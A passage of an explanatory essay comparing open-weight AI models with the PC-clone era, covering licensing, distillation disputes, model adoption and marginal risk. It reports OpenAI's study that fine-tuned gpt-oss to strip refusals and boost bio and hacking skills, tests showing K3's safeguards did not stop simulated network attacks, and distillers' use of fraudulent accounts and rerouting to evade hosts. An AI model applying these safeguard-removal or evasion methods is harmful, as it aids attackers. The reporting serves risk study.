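| Copyright claim, if weights have copyright | Only over missing notices and similar breaches | Against those who break the conditions | Against anyone who copies |
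| Contract claim | Very little to enforce | Against those who accepted the terms | Against a recipient who had promised not to share |
| Trade secret claim | None | None | Against the leaker and those who knew, while the secret lasts |

A company that uses a permissively licensed model has permission to use it, just as a clone maker that bought its BIOS from Phoenix had permission to use the BIOS, but the company pays nothing.

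The closest match for Eagle is a company that sells a product based on leaked weights. Eagle reproduced IBM's BIOS without a licence, just as such a company uses weights that the developer licensed only to a chosen group. But Eagle didn't need a leak, because it could buy the BIOS listing from a dealer. In that respect, it also resembles a company that is too large for Meta's standard licence but downloads Llama and uses it without asking.

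IBM had a stronger copyright case than a developer would have today, because it could rely on *Apple v. Franklin*. A developer suing over leaked weights in the United States would first have to persuade a court that copyright covers weights. However, it might also have a trade secret claim, which IBM did not have.

Winning would also achieve less than it did against Eagle, which had to halt production. A company caught using leaked weights could switch to a permissively licensed model, perhaps a somewhat weaker one, and private users could keep using the leaked files.

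## Where does AI still need reverse engineering?

Anyone can download a permissively licensed model in a few hours and lawfully use it without reverse-engineering it. But the download does not show how the developer trained the model, so a company that wants to build its own version has to work that out. Rivals also reverse-engineer hosted models they want to match, because they cannot get the weights.

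### What the weights leave out

By 1986 Compaq knew enough to release a next-generation PC, the Deskpro 386, before IBM did. A company that downloads Kimi K3 can run it, fine-tune it and sell the result, but can't repeat the process Moonshot used to make the model. Tse and colleagues, who favour open release in many cases, acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a model's training from start to finish without the datasets and training code.

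Outsiders cannot fully extract the training data from the weights. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, mentioned 20 trillion tokens of training data when he described K3's methods to reporters. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 80 terabytes, about fifty times the size of the K3 download. A model may recite passages that appeared often in its training data, but most of the text is lost. The weights also don't show what data the developer filtered out, in what order it used the rest, or which experiments failed.

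Developers publish some of their methods. Moonshot has described K3's new ways of handling long texts and passing information between layers. It credits them with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Huang also described a new optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights at each step of training. He said that training with it on 20 trillion tokens worked as well as training with older methods on 40 trillion. Other developers can try these ideas, but they would still have to find settings that work and assemble their own data.

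They would also need a lot of computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, that is about 8.7 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack paid, the run would cost roughly $17 million. This rough estimate covers one successful run and leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and later fine-tuning.

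A company can avoid most of this expense by training K3 further, and the result may be better than the original. But the company has to keep K3's architecture. Compaq was not tied to IBM's old design in this way when it moved to a new processor.

### Open-R1 and Olmo

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek described the training in a report but did not release the data or the training code. Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing site, set out to rebuild the missing parts in public. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) sets out a plan in three steps:

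1. Reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had made by training existing models on R1's answers.
2. Reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Hugging Face expected to need large new collections of mathematics, reasoning and programming problems.
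3. Go all the way from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to a finished reasoning model.

Hugging Face announced in May 2025 that it had completed the first step, but it has not announced that it has completed the other two. For the first step, the team collected and checked 350,000 of R1's worked solutions. It then used them to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, as Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* describes. The team was trying to match DeepSeek's own model of the same size.

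| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4% | 37.4% |

The two models perform about equally well, except on MATH-500. The 1.4-point lead on the AIME amounts to less than half a problem, since the test has only 30. In the narrow field of contest programming, a model with 32 billion weights, trained on R1's solutions to contest problems, even beat R1 on problems from the 2024 informatics olympiad.

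The training was fairly cheap. Hugging Face's instructions are for a single machine with eight H100s, which would cost about $16 an hour at Hyperstack's rate. But the team also had to run R1, a far larger model, to produce the solutions.

The team passed on R1's skill by training a Qwen model on R1's answers, but it did not discover how DeepSeek had taught R1 to reason. Alibaba has not published the Qwen model's own training data. The team reproduced the last and cheapest stage of the process and depended on DeepSeek and Alibaba for the rest.

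Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, avoids the problem by training its own models, called Olmo, and publishing the data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the training or change it. This makes Olmo closer than an ordinary open-weight release to IBM's manual, with its commented listing. But outsiders can learn only Ai2's training methods from Olmo, not DeepSeek's or Moonshot's, and the largest Olmo model published by the end of 2025 had 32 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as K3.

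### How distillation works

Hugging Face used distillation, which DeepSeek's licence for R1 allowed. Distillation also works on hosted models, since it requires only the model's answers.

The developer gathers questions, sends them to a strong model (the teacher), and discards the poor answers. It then fine-tunes its own model (the student) to give answers like the ones it kept. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), includes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because developers could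 use one expensive query repeatedly.

Distillation works better with the teacher's weights. Suppose a teacher completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. Someone with the weights can see all three figures and train the student to match them. A customer of a hosted model usually gets only the word "Canberra". The customer could ask a hundred times and count the answers, but would have to pay for all hundred to estimate the probabilities for one word.

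Many hosts also hide the model's full chain of reasoning, or show only a summary, partly because rivals could train on it. Distillers therefore try to get the model to output it.

### Is distillation like a clean room?

Cloning a BIOS and distilling a model both reproduce what the original does without copying its protected code or weights. Distillers never see the teacher model's weights, so they don't need to separate their teams, as BIOS cloners did, to prove they didn't copy them.

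A clean room controls what reaches the people writing the new program. Compaq's programmers worked from a specification that described IBM's BIOS in Compaq's own words. Distillation doesn't require this restatement, so the student model trains directly on the teacher model's answers, often millions of them.

That may matter little in copyright law, because a machine wrote the answers. Several specialists make this point in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, in rejecting the charge of theft. The main legal obstacle is contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms do too, unless it gives permission. Such terms are hard to enforce against a company abroad that opens accounts under false names.

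Someone distilling a hosted model also cannot work in private, because every question goes to the owner's computers. The owner can look for suspicious patterns, close accounts, or give worse answers to customers it suspects. Compaq could buy an IBM PC and run any test it liked, and IBM had no way of knowing.

The finished products also differ in how fully they copy the original. The BIOS had a limited number of functions, so a careful team could check them all. A language model can respond to any text, so a student model is trained on only a small sample of what its teacher can do. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

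The student model, however, doesn't have to match its teacher exactly. A PC program might fail if a clone stored the cursor's position in the wrong place in memory, but someone who wants a report summarised will accept any good summary. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98 percent of customers, a difference of 1 or 2 percent between K3 and the best closed models was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more.

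### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation months before K3 came out. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accepted that distillation itself was a legitimate method, which leading developers used to make smaller versions of their own models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about similar campaigns, which he attributed mostly to groups in China.

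On 22 July, five days before Moonshot released K3's weights, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes the post). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models in the same week, so it was not objecting to them as such.

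Huang had already denied on 21 July that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model, and credited its performance to Moonshot's own architecture. After Kratsios's post, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July. Fable 5 had actually been available for three days before it was suspended, and it returned on 1 July, so Moonshot could have had about 18 days of access before it launched K3.

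The dates rule out Fable 5 as the basis of K3 because, as Xian said, nobody could train a model of that size from scratch in so short a time. But distillation from Fable 5 could still have come at the very end, during fine-tuning, and LMSYS later retrained K3 on mathematics in twelve hours.

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described resellers, known as "transfer stations", that disguise where requests come from, and software that switches to another route when a host blocks one. They repeated the claim that Moonshot had used a significant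 amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

Some of the details are doubtful. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 and V3 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but their dates would still be wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI itself had released that model's weights under a permissive licence. These problems make the lists weak evidence about what any particular model was trained on, but they don't show that the campaigns did not happen.

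China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). The commerce ministry called them groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had a fair point about American companies, since Thinking Machines has said it used Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling. But Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to build on, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's answers without permission.

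The two governments were a little closer in private. US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation but said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side made no firm commitments.

On 11 September Anthropic published new figures, which the Chinese financial site JRJ summarised in *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot through 5,380 fraudulent accounts between May and July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Moonshot averaged fewer than 50 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a host that looked at each account separately might notice nothing unusual.

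Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as Kimi's. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, this exposed sensitive military and government data. If true, this was more like selling an IBM PC in another company's case than building a clone. It could also have given Moonshot real customers' questions and Claude's answers, which would be useful for training.

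Anthropic has responded by using classifiers to look for distillation, checking who is opening an account, and recognising related accounts by their behaviour. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*, Anthropic also shares warning signs with other companies and the authorities, and has changed its products to make their answers less useful for training a rival. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. A host may sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who would then get worse answers without knowing why.

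### How much does distillation explain?

The three agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, and the US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The lawyer and engineer Bahrad Sokhansanj urged policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before imposing restrictions (Sokhansanj (2026), *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

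Hu Dingkun argued in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily* (*正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*, 2026) that copying could not produce a model as strong as K3, just as copying homework could not produce a top student. Hu cited the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Chinese companies are as good at building models as the leading American ones. According to Chinese press coverage of Moonshot AI's denial, Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and strongly criticised K3's release, also accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance.

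The amount of data a company took from American models does not show how much that data helped, because a small amount of good material near the end of training can have a large effect. Hugging Face needed only 350,000 of R1's solutions to bring a small model up to the level of DeepSeek's own. So if a company took 20 billion tokens from American models and trained on 20 trillion in all, the borrowed part could still have a large effect, even though it would be only a thousandth of the total.

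Anthropic's counts are reasonable evidence of large-scale distillation, even though the company has an interest in the dispute. They show what Moonshot collected, but not how much it improved K3. Measuring the improvement would require training K3 with and without Claude's answers, and only Moonshot has the data to do that. On the public evidence, distillation probably helped Chinese developers catch up faster, particularly in skills such as programming, but it does not explain K3's architecture or the main part of its training.

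Keeping the weights closed prevents exact copying. Moonshot could not obtain Claude itself by asking it questions, and it would have to question each new version to learn from it. But a company that sells a model's answers cannot entirely prevent customers from training their own models on them. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable 5's answers, some of what K3 learned from a closed model is now in a file that anyone can download, and neither Anthropic nor Moonshot can recall it.

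## Who profits when weights spread?

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It runs them on servers in the United States and told congressional investigators that it had never paid a Chinese model developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). IBM also earned nothing when Compaq sold a PC, and other firms eventually took over the standard IBM had set. An open-weight developer could lose control of a standard in the same way, but only if its popular model becomes one first.

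### What ties a user to a model?

A PC program was written for one family of processors and a particular operating system. It usually didn't run at all on an incompatible computer, so a company that had bought PC software had to keep buying PCs.

A program that uses a language model sends it text and gets text back. Most models can handle the same plain-language request, and many hosting companies accept requests in a format OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can often switch models by changing the model's name and the address that receives the requests.

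Most of the work of switching comes from the new model answering a little differently. Staff may have spent weeks finding instructions that suit the old model, and they have to test everything again. If the company has fine-tuned Qwen, it can't move the altered weights into Llama, but it can fine-tune Llama on the same training examples.

In an estimate for the same investigators, the food delivery company DoorDash said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. It had put 25 Chinese model families to real use, spending at least $5,000 running each. A company that runs 25 families side by side doesn't depend much on any one of them.

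Some analysts expect developers' ties to a model family to become stronger. theCUBE Research argues that a family with models of every size "can become a standard" because developers can move from a small model to a large one without leaving it. That is a good reason to stay, but it doesn't make leaving difficult. Llama also came in several sizes, and it lost its lead within about a year.

### How Llama lost its lead

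Meta's first LLaMA models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, sizes that suited the chips researchers already had. According to The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, LLaMA quickly became the default for research. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how many Chinese developers also began by building on Llama and its architecture. One of them, 01.AI, came about as close as anyone to making a Llama clone. It trained its own weights for its Yi models but used Llama's architecture, so software written for Llama could run them with little change.

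Alibaba's Qwen then overtook Llama. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked Hugging Face downloads and counted derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 percent in August 2024. Constellation Research quotes later figures from Hugging Face.

| | Llama | Qwen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, September 2025 | 323.7 million | 325.4 million | Lambert and Brand |
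| Total downloads, March 2026 | 476.0 million | 942.1 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 11% | 69% | Lambert and Brand |
| All derivatives, August 2026 | About 32,000 | 151,448 | Constellation Research |

The ATOM Project partly blames Meta's restrictive licence, and notes that Meta was competing almost alone against at least five strong Chinese laboratories. The licence was probably the smaller problem, since Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise from the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, when Alibaba still restricted the use of two of the model's sizes. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment, and Meta has since turned towards closed models.

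IBM lost control of the PC standard, but the standard survived, and clone makers had to stay compatible with it for years. Meta instead lost users to a replacement. Developers starting a new project could choose the better model, so Alibaba didn't need to make Qwen compatible with Llama, and it could lose its own lead just as easily.

Usage figures already show a different leader. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, gave Lambert and Brand data on the ten open models that processed the most text each month. Meta's share of that text fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later. The zero means only that no Llama model was still in the top ten. By then DeepSeek led with 31.1 percent, followed by the phone maker Xiaomi with 27.2 percent.

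### What download counts miss

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a large model once to its own servers adds one, no matter how much it uses the model.

Small models therefore dominate download totals. Those with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Qwen's lead in downloads is weak evidence of which large models businesses rely on.

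Download counts also disagree. Alibaba said in August 2026 that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Fortune (2026) reported that claim alongside Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a rate that would give only about 920 million in six months. Alibaba may have included other websites or other kinds of model, so its total is not comparable with Google's and Meta's.

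Two counts of Hugging Face downloads both put China ahead of the United States but differ on China's share. Meinhardt and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers 15.8 percent. Hugging Face (2026) gives Chinese models 41 percent in the year to February 2026. Much of the difference may come from how each count treats models with no clear home country, which make up about half of all downloads.

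Download counts also miss older models that are still in use. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, covers language models built by governments outside the United States and China, as of January 2026. These projects named an existing model as their base 36 times, including Llama 14 times and Qwen 5 times. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Greece all have national models built on Llama. These national models are the closest thing Meta has to IBM's installed base of PCs, but they tie the governments to Meta only loosely, because each government can build its next model on something else.

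### Chips, hosting and applications

Running a free model still costs money. A company that runs Kimi K3 on rented chips pays a cloud provider, which has bought the chips from Nvidia. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, the newsletter writer peteridah argues that open weights make it harder for a model's owner to charge for each use, but lead more organisations to buy computing power. Nvidia also sells chips to the developers of hosted models, so it gains either way. It also gives away its own models, called Nemotron. Microsoft had a similar reason to want cheap PCs, because more PCs meant more sales of its operating system.

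Nvidia is the best candidate to profit from open weights as Intel did from PC clones. Every large model needs accelerators, and few companies can make good ones. But Intel's rivals had to reproduce its instructions exactly, or PC programs would not run, whereas a different chip can use the same weights once someone has adapted the software. Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips. So Nvidia's position depends more than Intel's did on the quality and supply of its chips, and on the software people have written for them.

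Hosting companies look more like the clone makers. Any of them can offer the same weights, so a customer who dislikes one host's price can switch to another. The largest cloud companies are better off because they already have the data centres and the customers. Ferrari reports that Microsoft said in June 2026 it was considering running DeepSeek V4 or another open model on its own cloud, as a cheaper option for its Copilot Cowork assistant.

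Cloud companies also profit from closed models. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which buys Amazon's chips and cloud services. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026. Grogan notes that the valuation relied partly on Amazon's own assumptions, so the gain was on paper.

Application companies can do very well out of free weights. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Much of that value must come from Cursor's customers and product, because any competitor could also start from Kimi K2.5. Cursor has more in common with Lotus 1-2-3, a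 successful program on another company's platform, than with Microsoft.

None of these companies has an equivalent to Microsoft's software, which almost every PC needed and which Microsoft could charge for on each machine. Linux is a better guide to who profits. Peteridah, a former Unix administrator, notes that the largest fortunes from Linux went to companies such as Google and Amazon, which built businesses on it without paying for an operating system, rather than to the companies that sold Linux.

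Developers of open models have to earn money in other ways. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a popular free model can bring it customers. Some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, but a developer can't impose such terms on copies it has already released under a permissive licence.

### The House chairmen's warning

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They found that American businesses already used these models widely because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They also found that much of this use was hard to track,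 since anyone can download a model without dealing with its developer.

The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the warning was that Chinese models, once established, would take several years to remove and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword is less definite. They write that technologies like Huawei's usually take years to remove, and argue that AI is following the same pattern. They also write that replacing models derived from Chinese ones "can take months of work". DoorDash's estimate also points to months. Removal across the whole economy could still take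 years if thousands of companies had to find every model first.

A company in 1988 knew which computers it owned, but a company today may not know which open-weight models it uses. Cursor's users learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model only after an outside developer identified it. Once a company has identified the model, replacing it is much easier than replacing PCs was. A business that gave up the IBM standard had to replace its computers, expansion cards and programs, while one that gives up Qwen can keep its servers, data and most of its software.

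Alibaba also has little direct control over a company like Airbnb, because it can't switch off the copies Airbnb runs. Airbnb depends on Alibaba mainly for better future models. The main drawback of leaving is having to use a weaker or more expensive model. In the most recent ranking the chairmen reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A competitive American model would mostly remove that drawback, and the chairmen recommend a national effort to build one. Anysphere told them it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but it has set no timetable.

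### What hosted models still earn

Chinese open models reached nearly 30 percent of all queries on OpenRouter in some weeks of mid-2026, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Other models, both open and closed, handled the rest. OpenRouter is an imperfect sample. Its customers can compare prices for every request, which probably favours cheap models, but its data omit companies that run models on their own machines. Memorandum also cites the investor Martin Casado's estimate that an American startup that has chosen open weights has about an 80 percent chance of using Chinese models.

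Open models could also handle most queries without earning most of the revenue. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one investor said that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of businesses' queries and that OpenAI or Anthropic might get the rest. In the same article, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

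Suppose open models handle 95 of every 100 queries at 1 cent each, and hosted models handle the other 5 at 50 cents each. Customers then pay 95 cents for the open models and $2.50 for the hosted ones, so 72 percent of the money goes to hosted models. If hosted queries cost only 10 cents each, that share falls to 34 percent.

Grogan predicts that this premium will disappear, because training larger models no longer gives a developer a lasting advantage. Investors disagreed, at least in February 2026, when they valued Anthropic at $380 billion. DeepSeek had released its cheaply trained R1 a year earlier, and Grogan considers that model decisive evidence against the hosted developers. Grogan attributes much of the valuation to cloud companies investing in their own customers, and a valuation does not measure what a company earns.

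Hosted developers have one advantage that IBM lacked once clones ran the same programs as its PC. Nobody else can sell Claude's weights, and the open models that compete with Claude are only approximate substitutes. Anthropic can charge more as long as customers have work where the difference matters.

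## Who is harmed or helped when no one controls a model?

When IBM lost control of the PC, it bore most of the losses, and buyers got cheaper machines. Users of open-weight models gain in a similar way, but a capable model can also hurt people who had no part in releasing or using it. If criminals use one to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer from the developer's decision to release it. The people shown in the sexual images in the San Francisco lawsuit of 2024 had probably never heard of the models used to make them.

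PC clones added little danger of misuse, because IBM did not supervise what its customers did with their machines. A fraudster who kept false accounts on a Compaq could have kept them on an IBM PC. A company that hosts an AI model can supervise its customers and refuse dangerous requests, so a victim may be worse off if the attacker can download a model instead. The added harm depends on what the attacker could have done without the downloaded model.

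### Marginal risk

Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, treats marginal risk as one useful way to judge open-weight models, but warns that small increases in risk can add up.

Suppose criminals commit 100 break-ins a year by tricking hosted models into helping them. A new open-weight model raises that to 105, so its marginal risk is 5 break-ins a year. Its developer may find that acceptable, and the next developer will then measure its own model against 105. If ten releases in a row each raise the number by 5 percent, the annual total reaches about 163, although no single release added more than 8.

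Real cases are harder to calculate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations do not even systematically compare a new model with what is already available.

The comparison between an open and a closed model can also change after release, because a host can keep improving the closed model's safeguards. If the two models seem equally dangerous when tested on release day, the test may underestimate the risk the open one adds later.

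Developers of closed models use the argument too, as Anthropic did when it compared Fable 5 with Kimi K2.7 and other models.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI made the most thorough published attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. In August 2025 it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it tried to turn the larger one into a tool for biological attacks and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Other developers had mostly reported how often their unaltered models refused dangerous requests.

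The researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its other abilities.

They then trained separate versions of the model for biology and hacking. They trained the biology version to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted into laboratory instructions. They trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately weak systems to find a hidden piece of text.

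The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models | Usually the best, but often by a small margin | No comparison |
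| Human experts | Better on one set of written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory instructions | No measured comparison; the model failed every simulated network unless it had hints |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach High, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

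OpenAI was judging its own product, but it assumed an attacker with generous resources and OpenAI's best training methods. It altered only gpt-oss. The other open models might have scored higher after the same treatment, so the study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do.

The tests may also understate what an attacker could do, because the training sets were small, the hacking tools were basic, and a real attacker could keep experimenting for longer. They measured how well the models answered questions and solved puzzles, not whether a person using one could carry out an attack.

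Zhang points out that on one biology test, the best models, both open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts. If existing models are already near expert level, a finding that gpt-oss adds little to them is only partly reassuring. Wallace and colleagues accept this point and recommend that developers consider the total danger as well as the increase. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

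The results are now more useful as an example of method than as a description of open models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has since found that models outperform PhD-level biologists and chemists at solving laboratory problems, where the altered gpt-oss had fallen short of experts. The finding is not specific to open models, but the report cites outside data that put open models only four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability.

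### How far do open models trail in hacking?

In July 2026 AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking alone. It matched an open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had similar results, then counted the months between their release dates.

The best open-weight model AISI had tested was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a longer test, an attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

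The longer test is weaker evidence, because AISI has few simulated networks and a model may get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

A gap in months also shows only how long open models took to match an older closed model, not how far they are from the newest ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat them.

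Kimi K3 was an early test case. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the hosted version before Moonshot released the weights. A full attack on the simulated network takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

CAISI (2026) also reports how well the models exploited 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

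K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, and the testers had given K3 initial access. Even so, the two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it the same kind of access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes published these findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later.

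### What a few months are worth

The gap gives defenders time to prepare. A software company with access to the best closed model can use it to find flaws in its own products and fix them before attackers get a similar model without safeguards.

The same gap limits what a cautious developer can achieve alone. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept Mythos off the public market because of its hacking ability. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched the April version between August and November 2026, though K3's results in July suggest that matching it may take longer. Once another developer releases a model with the same hacking ability, withholding Mythos no longer protects anyone from that ability.

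Developers can fix many software flaws within a few months, though a fix helps only people who install it. Defences against biological attacks probably take longer to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites examples including checking orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines, which need laboratories, factories and agreements between companies. The same delay before open models catch up with closed ones could therefore be useful for software security but nearly worthless for defence against biological attacks.

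### The attacks of autumn 2026

Evidence of actual misuse is less precise than the test results. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers used software frameworks, built for authorised security tests, that let a model plan an attack, run hacking tools and learn from each failure.

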